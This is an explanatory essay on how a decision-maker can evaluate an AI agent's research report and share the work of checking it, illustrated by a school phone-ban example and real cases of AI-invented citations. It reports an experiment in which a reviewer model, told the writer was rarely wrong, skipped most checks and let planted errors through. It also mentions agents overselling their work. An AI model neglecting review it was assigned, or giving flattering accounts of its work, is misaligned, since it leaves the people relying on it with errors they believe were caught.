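Plans can be judged with some accuracy before their outcomes are known, and AI models are sometimes better at it than people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site. Models compared every pair of projects and predicted which would raise more. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best of the human forecasters, who were 346 managers and three trained investors.

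That task was easier to define than the board's. All the projects had the same goal, and each outcome was a sum of money that was known soon. The models also judged other people's projects rather than defending a plan of their own. Still, the finding suggests the board should ask a model for probabilities as well as advice.

Good advice can also produce different results for different people. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave half of a group of Kenyan business owners a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions over WhatsApp. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, the 640 owners reported their revenues and profits for about two and a half months. On average, the assistant made no significant difference, but owners who had been doing well gained more than 15%, while those who had been doing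 badly lost nearly 10%.

The two groups received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger ones picked suggestions that fitted their business. Even when AI models do all the work, it matters which one carries out the plan. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) found that on one AI-training task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran successfully when the same model implemented them, but only 42% when GPT-5 implemented them. The board therefore has to judge whether its own schools can carry out the ban, which the studies of other schools can't show.

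### Assumptions and constraints

A plan's assumptions are often easier to check than its conclusion. The board can ask the agent to list everything that has to be true for the ban to work. The board can then add anything the agent missed and separate the assumptions it can check now from those it can't.

| Assumption | How to check it before the vote |
|---|---|
| Lockable pouches cost $25 each | Get a quote from the supplier |
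| Schools may legally hold phones all day | Ask the board's lawyer |
| Results from secondary schools also apply to primary pupils | Look for studies that report them separately |
| Teachers will enforce the ban every day | Ask them, although only a trial will show |
| Pupils won't turn to games on school laptops instead | Only a trial will show |

Some assumptions are claims about the present, which the board can check against sources like any other claim in the report. One AI idea that Si and colleagues tested relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and another relied on two real datasets that lacked the information it needed. A search would have revealed the missing dataset before anyone spent 100 hours on the project.

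The list also shows how much has to go right. If a plan needs four things to happen and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance that all four happen is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the plan will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed.

The board should then compare the plan with its limits on money, staff time and dates. At $25 each, pouches for a district of 4,000 pupils cost $100,000. If the board has $60,000, it can't carry out the plan as written, however good the evidence for phone bans is.

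Si and colleagues found that the AI ideas were worse at staying within limits on time and money, although the instructions asked for projects that would take at most three months. Six of the 24 AI ideas proposed studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the 19 human ideas needed that change. One of the replaced studies would have used native speakers, and it was a large part of what had excited the reviewers about the idea. The gap between AI and human ideas remained when these six projects were left out, so unrealistic plans explain only a little of it.

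Zhang and colleagues criticise a benchmark that estimates a plan's feasibility from how often other papers cite the work behind each step. Citation counts don't show whether a method suits this particular plan or whether the plan's steps fit together.

### What happened to similar plans

Planners often estimate costs and benefits by thinking through the details of their own project. In reference class forecasting, the planner instead starts with a group of similar past projects, looks at the range of their results, and moves the estimate towards that range unless there is good evidence that this project differs. Flyvbjerg, a leading advocate of the method, presents it in *From Nobel Prize to project management* as a remedy for both honest optimism and deliberately flattering estimates.

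The evidence for reference class forecasting comes mostly from construction and other large projects. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tested it on real project data and found it more accurate than common alternatives for both cost and time. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* examined 107 major projects and found that the average cost overrun fell from 38% to 5% after planners began to use the method, though other changes over the same years may have contributed.

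The board can judge a phone ban by the record of earlier bans. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026) followed about 3.3 million US students in 4,600 schools, some of which had begun locking phones in pouches. Test scores grew by about 0.01 standard deviations a year more in the schools that used pouches. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found average effects close to zero, with modest gains in high schools and small losses in middle schools.

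The corrected average in the invented phone-ban report is 0.06, about six times the annual gain that Burland and colleagues found. The two figures could still be compatible if the gains accumulate, since an extra 0.01 every year would put pupils about 0.06 ahead after six years. The study found signs that the gains continue after the first year, but few schools have had bans long enough to show when the gains stop. The board should ask the agent how many years its 0.06 covers, and expect much less than that in the first year.

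### Imagining that the plan has failed

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) recommends that a team imagine its project has already failed and explain why. Members separately write down their reasons, including any they would normally leave unsaid out of politeness. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all are listed, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

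There is little research on this question, according to *The premortem*. It also points out that in a 1989 experiment, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. The experiment is often miscited as showing that this exercise makes people 30% better at identifying an event's causes.

Later experiments provide better support. When 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, imagining its failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful only if it is warranted, so a study of 101 programme managers and engineers is more informative because it examined the risks they found. Their teams reviewed a plan, based on a real case, to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that imagined failure found more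 risks that a panel judged both creative and plausible, and were better at finding serious risks that people in the real case had missed. *Premortem light* reports that teams using a shorter version made better plans and fewer errors without taking more time overall.

Board members should write down why the plan might fail before asking an agent for more reasons, because its list may influence theirs. At least some reasons should be things the board controls. The board can fix "Teachers stopped checking the pouches by November", but it can't address "parents turned against the ban" until someone works out why they did.

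### The option that the agent rejected

The board will try only one option, so it should examine the others before deciding. It can ask for the strongest case against the ban and for the best alternative, such as banning phones only during lessons. It should also ask what would have to be true for the alternative to be better. For example, the alternative might be better if teachers can't spare ten minutes each morning to lock the pouches, and the board can check whether they have that time.

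Models may favour some options whatever the circumstances. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) posed seven common business dilemmas to several models. The models mostly chose fashionable answers, such as long-term over short-term strategies, even when the company's details changed. This is a reason to ask for the alternative, though it doesn't show that asking produces better decisions.

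The board can test its agent for this habit by starting a new conversation, describing a district where pupils rarely use phones in class and money is short, and asking for a recommendation. If the agent again recommends pouches for the whole day and gives the same reasons, the board's circumstances probably had little influence on the original advice.

### Turning the plan into forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of a change of a given size in a given measure by a given date, if the board takes a particular action. If the board doesn't take that action, the forecast is void. A claim like "Phone bans improve results" can't be scored, because it has no date, measure or amount.

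The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (*p* − *o*)². A perfect forecast scores 0, a fully certain but wrong one scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For several forecasts, the score is the average.

Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

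Suppose the agent and the board each estimate the chances of two outcomes of a whole-day ban with pouches that starts in September 2027. The first is that the share of pupils misusing phones in class, according to a staff survey, will fall by at least 15 percentage points by June 2028. Burland and colleagues found an average fall of 28 points, so both think this likely. The second is that test scores will rise by at least 0.05 standard deviations more than in similar schools without a ban. The agent puts the chance of this at 60%, based on the report's average of 0.06. The board has looked at the national studies and puts it at 10%.

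In this invented example, misuse falls by 22 points and test scores rise by 0.01.

| Forecast | Happened? | Agent | Agent's score | Board | Board's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse falls by at least 15 points | Yes | 85% | (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 | 80% | (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Test scores rise by at least 0.05 | No | 60% | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 | 10% | (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | | 0.025 |

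The board did much better, but two forecasts are weak evidence of skill. Under the agent's probabilities, this pair of results had a 34% chance (0.85 × 0.40). Under the board's, it had a 72% chance (0.80 × 0.90), only about twice as high. The board would have to collect scores over many decisions to find out whose forecasts to trust.

The test-score result is also uncertain. With 4,000 pupils in the district and 4,000 in the comparison schools, chance differences between pupils alone give a standard error of about 0.02, twice the effect that Burland and colleagues found. The district could measure a fall in scores even if the ban had raised them slightly. The national studies will remain better evidence of the effect on scores than the board's own results.

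### Committing in stages

The board could start with two schools, rewrite the forecasts for them, and decide in advance what would make it stop. A trial this small can show whether teachers enforce the ban and how pupils react, though it can't detect a gain of 0.01 in test scores.

The stopping conditions should allow for the trouble such plans usually cause at first. Allcott and colleagues found that disciplinary incidents rose and pupils' well-being fell in the first year, but the disciplinary effects later faded and the effect on well-being became positive. Suspensions rose by an average of 16% in that first year, according to Education Week (2026). A board that promised to stop if suspensions rose at all would probably abandon a ban that was going normally.

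If the two schools usually have 50 suspensions a year, a typical rise would bring them to 58, and chance could easily move that number by seven or eight either way. The conditions might therefore look like this.

| Date | Continue if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Nine in ten pupils have locked their phones away when staff check | Fix enforcement before adding schools |
| June 2028 | Misuse is down by at least 15 points and there have been fewer than 75 suspensions | End the trial |
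| June 2029 | Suspensions for the year are back to 60 or fewer | End the ban |

As with a spot check, the board should set these numbers beforehand, because members may want to relax them once they have defended the ban in public. Starting small also has drawbacks. If the ban works, pupils in the other schools wait longer for the benefit, and two schools that volunteer may be more enthusiastic than the rest.

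### What the evidence can't decide

*Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026) reports a dispute over whether Burland and colleagues' result, 0.0087 standard deviations before rounding, is large enough to matter. Barshay considers it tiny and notes that an effect ten times as large would still be quite small. Tom Kane, a co-author of the study, replies that a $25 pouch is better value than tutoring that costs thousands of dollars per student. The report also describes the gain as one to two extra weeks of learning a year, which sounds much larger than 0.0087.

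More data could show whether the gain is real and how long it lasts, but not whether it is worth a year of extra suspensions. An agent that recommends a ban has already weighed the gain against the suspensions, often without saying so. The board can ask the agent to state the weights it used and show how much they would have to change before it recommended something else.

Nobody can look up the right weights or infer them from the results. As Baron and Hershey note, an outcome provides no information about what the decision-maker valued. Board members can speak for their own priorities, but pupils, parents and teachers will live with the ban, so the board has to ask them what they would give up for it.

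## How much of the checking stays with the user?

An agent can write the phone-ban report in minutes, but the school board then needs hours to check it. Delegation saves time only if checking the report and dealing with any errors the board misses take less time than writing it by hand.

### When delegation pays

Let *I* be the hours spent writing the request, *C* the hours spent checking, *R* the hours spent on repairs, and *H* the hours needed to do the work by hand. If *n* errors slip through and each costs *c* hours to deal with later, delegation pays when

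*I* + *C* + *R* + *nc* < *H*.

Suppose each claim takes six minutes to check, so checking 20 claims takes 2 hours and checking all 120 takes 12 hours. As before, 6 of the 120 claims are wrong, and the checker catches every error in the claims they check. Suppose also that the request takes an hour to write, each error found takes half an hour to repair, and an employee would need 40 hours to research the question without an agent.

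| Hours | No checks | 20 random checks | All 120 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Repairs | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Errors left (average) | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Total if each costs 1 hour | 7 | 8.5 | 16 |
| Total if each costs 10 hours | 61 | 53.5 | 16 |

If a missed error takes an hour to put right, not checking at all takes the least time. If it takes ten hours, only a full check is quicker than doing the work by hand. Checking starts to save time at 2.5 hours, because the board needs an average of 20 random checks (two hours) to find one error and another half hour to repair it. Stopping at 20 checks is never the quickest option in this calculation, whatever the values of *C* and *R*. The reason to check 20 is to find out whether the report is fit to use.

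*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) finds similar jumps in a formal model. A small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can change whether it is best to do the work oneself, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking.

Errors usually differ in how much harm they do, though. Suppose a wrong average effect would lead the board to spend $100,000 on phone pouches that don't help. At $50 an hour, that money would pay for 2,000 hours of staff time. If the average has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 100 hours, more than twice the time needed to do all the research by hand. Twenty random checks have a one-in-six chance of including the average, so they lower the expected loss only to about 83 hours. Spending half an hour checking the average would eliminate the expected loss if the checker is certain to spot the error, and halve it if the checker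 has an even chance.

A member of staff could make the same mistake, so only the agent's extra errors should count against it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) therefore divides the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an error. The result is the most time an extra error can waste, on average, before the tool stops saving time overall. In one of its examples, consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the tool saved time overall only if each extra wrong answer wasted less than about 47 minutes (11.5 / 0.245).

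The same reasoning applies to the research tool that finished a literature search in 19 minutes but missed half the studies. Its speed is useful only if someone can find the missing studies with little effort or the decision doesn't depend on them.

### How long review and repair take

The best figures on review time come from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. According to Lijo, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one. If an expert reviews every output, even an instant, perfect model can make the work at most 3.7 times faster (404/109). At the same ratio, a 40-hour report would take about 11 hours to review, close to the 12 hours for checking all 120 claims.

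Repairs reduce the gain further. GPT-5's work was often worse than the expert's own, and if the expert redid every failed task from scratch, the process was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Newer models fail less often, which brings the speedup closer to its maximum, but they don't raise that maximum much because most of the remaining time is the expert's.

Lijo also reanalysed METR's study of 16 experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025. After others reviewed their code, the programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing it when they had been allowed to use AI and 9.7 minutes when they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

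### Do users check?

Most people don't open the sources an AI cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), only 1% of visits to a results page with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found in a user study of several chatbots that ChatGPT's users checked references the most, but they clicked on them only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. In a workplace survey, *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026), 52% of respondents said they never or rarely clicked the sources in answers from their company's human resources tool.

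Many of those questions probably mattered less than a school policy, and people do check more when they see a reason to. In interviews for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants said they decided whether to check by considering how badly an error would affect them.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for signs that users were checking answers. Users replied to an answer that contained something checkable in 368,644 cases, and in 28.7% of those they asked for support for the answer or disputed it. An AI model labelled the replies. The true rate of checking could be higher, because the logs don't show whether anyone opened a link or looked elsewhere. But the 28.7% also includes replies that asked the chatbot "are you sure?", which is a weak check.

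Heavy questioning was less common in conversations that began with a writing request (5.2%) than in those about technical problems (14.0%). One possible reason is that bad technical advice fails when the user tries it, while a bad paragraph can still read well. In this respect, a research report is closer to a piece of writing than to technical advice.

Answers often sounded better sourced than they were. Biswas and Lin's software detected appeals to research, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of the answers, but web addresses in only 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, since about a third of the detected appeals in a small manual check were false alarms. The second may be too low, because the collections had lost some of the original links. Even so, a user who reads "research shows" in an answer will usually have no link to check.

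Plausible text seems to make people less careful. In the study of chatbot references, users were satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people did three tasks with a model that had been fed believable falsehoods. Those who relied most on it often pasted whole paragraphs without first understanding the task, and they sometimes accepted a falsehood after hesitating over it. Neither study compared fluent and clumsy versions of the same text, so they can't show how much of this trust comes from the prose. The closest evidence is the finding by Steyvers's team that longer explanations raise readers' confidence without making the answers more accurate.

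Citations can have the same effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had more confidence in AI answers that came with sources. People who verified the sources got better at judging when to rely on the answers, though some still relied on them too much. The phone-ban report's 60 citations could therefore reassure the board before anyone has opened one.

Marking the doubtful parts of an answer helps people check in the right places. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing a model's uncertainty. With marks on specific relations within the answer, participants searched the web in 33.9% of cases where the AI was wrong and 15.7% of cases where it was right. They also clicked links more often when it was wrong (20.4% against 11.8%). With a single mark for the whole answer, participants searched more often but less selectively,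 in 51.2% of wrong cases and 39.7% of right ones. Without any marks, participants checked wrong answers no more often than right ones.

### Who paid when the checking failed

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare penalties. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August, a journalist told the department that the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that they did not exist. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a design principle. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article argued against the kind of system in question. A title search would have exposed the invented books, but checking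 whether Carney's article supported the principle required reading it.

The journalist learned of the errors from a welfare academic, whom Fortune (2025) identifies as Chris Rudge of Sydney University. Neither Deloitte's review nor the department had caught them before publication.

The department's letters show that Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and accepted that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte had not followed its own policy on telling clients about AI. The department demanded back the last instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract, and Deloitte refunded it. Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect its findings or recommendations. The department paid the rest of the cost and had to get the report corrected.

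Similar cases have followed. Deloitte allegedly cited fake studies in a million-dollar health report for a Canadian province (Paoli, Fortune, 2025). KPMG withdrew a report on AI that appeared to contain invented material (The Irish Times, June 2026). In November 2026, Accenture faced accusations that a major research paper contained up to 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, TechRadar, 2026).

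A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 712 court decisions about AI-invented material at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, according to Vaquill AI, a legal AI company. Part of the rise may be because judges and opposing lawyers are looking harder for such material.

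In March 2026, a US appeals court punished two Tennessee lawyers whose briefs contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. Each had to pay $15,000, and together they had to cover their opponents' legal fees for the appeal and double costs, according to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). The court didn't expressly find that the lawyers had used AI. It had asked them whether they had and how they had checked their citations, but they refused to answer.

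The people who find the errors also bear costs, which can be hard to recover. A New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, after he gave them the "runaround" when they tried to collect (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). The judge had already imposed sanctions that ended the case, which can penalize the client too.

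The most serious consequences came when West Midlands Police, in England, used information from Microsoft's Copilot in preparing the case for barring Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The information included a football match that Copilot had invented. The chief constable repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force had used AI, then admitted it weeks later, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. In January 2026, after the supporters had missed the Birmingham match, the home secretary declared that she had no confidence in the chief constable, the first such declaration in two decades (The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026)).

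The police inspectorate blamed confirmation bias, saying the force had stopped being open-minded and read new information as support for what it already believed. The invented match was only one part of the case for the ban. A school board that already favours a phone ban could make the same mistake by closely checking the studies that oppose a ban and accepting the rest without the same scrutiny.

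### Who is responsible under the rules?

In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, Judge Bush (2026) repeated a rule from an earlier decision that no court filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". The rule applies whether the citation came from AI or another source. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a 2026 court rule that likewise requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately.

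The American Bar Association's guidance is less specific. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI and says the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill AI. Lawyers therefore decide how much checking is enough, but they still answer for the result. In a Delaware case, a local lawyer took responsibility for false citations in a brief he had received at the last minute. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken the conduct rules, but fined only the colleagues, $3,000 each (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

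These rules don't bind a school board, but they are a sensible standard for any source its decision depends on. Before relying on the report, the board should also read the AI company's terms to see who must check the output and whether the company limits what it will pay for errors. Australia's department could recover money because Deloitte's final payment depended on the report being of professional quality. A board that runs the agent itself has no consultant to ask for a refund, so it bears the whole loss unless the terms give it a claim against the AI company.

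### Dividing the work

| Who | Best use | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Attach a passage to each claim, mark doubtful claims, list sources it couldn't open and questions it couldn't answer | It can't list a gap it didn't notice |
| A program or second model | Test links, match quotations, pick out claims for a person to check | It may do less if told that the agent is reliable |
| The organisation | Give a named person enough time to check, and the power to hold the report back | It has a policy that nobody follows |
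| The user | Decide what matters, judge whether the evidence fits the case, accept the risk | They assume that everyone else's checks have covered this |

The agent should mark its uncertainty on particular claims, because people in the uncertainty experiment chose what to check best when the marks were placed that way. A checker can start from a note like "The effect in primary schools is an extrapolation from secondary schools", but not from a general warning at the front of the report.

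A second model can reduce the number of claims a person has to check. Checking the 18 or so claims that a screening model like *DeepFact*'s would flag takes 1.8 hours. The other 102 would take 10.2 hours and contain one or two of the six errors, so checking them all is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than about seven hours, compared with 2.5 hours without screening. Claims that could reverse the recommendation need a person's attention even if the model passes them.

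The second model may check less if the board tells it that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it checked thoroughly and caught every wrong figure. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it made no checks on 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment covered one model, and its instructions put a price on each check and each missed error, so other reviewers may behave differently. The board can avoid the problem by leaving the agent's reputation out of the request.

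An organisation needs more than a policy to ensure that its staff check AI output. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had rules and training on AI when it filed a motion containing invented material in April 2026. It told the court that its staff had not followed them (Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). Its standard review also missed the errors (Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*), which opposing lawyers found.

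A manager can confirm that a check took place by asking for what it should have produced. The court in the Tennessee case ordered the lawyers to hand over a copy of every authority they had cited, with the quoted passages highlighted, and to explain how they had checked them. The board can ask its checker to do the same for the claims behind the recommendation. If the checker can't produce a highlighted copy of a study, they haven't shown that they read it.

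The checker should also have subject knowledge where possible, although even the specialists in *DeepFact* missed many errors when they worked alone.

Before the agent starts, the board has to decide which outcomes matter and how large an effect would justify a ban. Afterwards, the board has to judge whether evidence from other schools applies to its own. A model can help with both, for example by pointing out that all five studies come from secondary schools. But the members know what their teachers will put up with, and they will have to defend the decision to parents.

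### Will the burden shrink?

Lijo's experiment suggests that review can waste money when the work is already very accurate. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, wrote 140 briefs of nine financial figures each, and an automatic audit found no errors except those Lijo had planted. In one part of the study, Sonnet 5.5 checked every line of 20 briefs with no planted errors and corrected nothing. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost more than twice as much as having Sonnet do the work alone, and took about three times as long.

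These were figures copied or calculated from company accounts, a much easier task than a research report. Lijo also couldn't have said that review was unnecessary if a program hadn't compared every brief with the right answers. The board would have to establish by hand that it could skip review. If an error wastes ten hours, a six-minute random check takes more time than it saves on average when fewer than about 1% of claims are wrong. By the rule of three, the board would need roughly 285 checks that find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. Those checks would take more than 28 hours, though the board could count checks from earlier reports by the same version of the agent.

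Improvements to an agent may save users time without reducing the errors that get through. In Lijo's mathematical model, users check less as the agent improves. They stop when further checking isn't worth the effort, which leaves about the same share of errors in the finished work. The work becomes more accurate only when the agent is good enough to go unchecked. The model assumes that users judge the agent's error rate correctly, and those who trust it too much will let more errors through.

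If the board needs four hours to decide what it wants, read the main studies and weigh the recommendation, even an instant report with no false claims can make a 40-hour job at most ten times faster. Better agents will also leave people with a larger share of the difficult questions, because users will start to delegate tasks that are very hard to check once the easier ones go well. Greenblatt expected the overselling he saw in agents to persist longest on those tasks.

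Users may spend the saved time on more work instead of closer checking. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that delegation lets a person get more done but disengages them from the output. If the board commissions ten reports a year instead of one, it has less time to study the evidence behind each recommendation.

Some users have reached the limit of what they are willing to check. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study, found that people got the promised efficiency only after they had verified the AI's work, and that 22 of them had stopped using AI for particular tasks while keeping it for others. For the phone-ban report, it probably makes sense to let software check the links, quotations and sums as it becomes reliable enough, and to spend the time saved on questions that no agent can answer from published studies, such as whether the district's teachers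 would enforce a ban every day.
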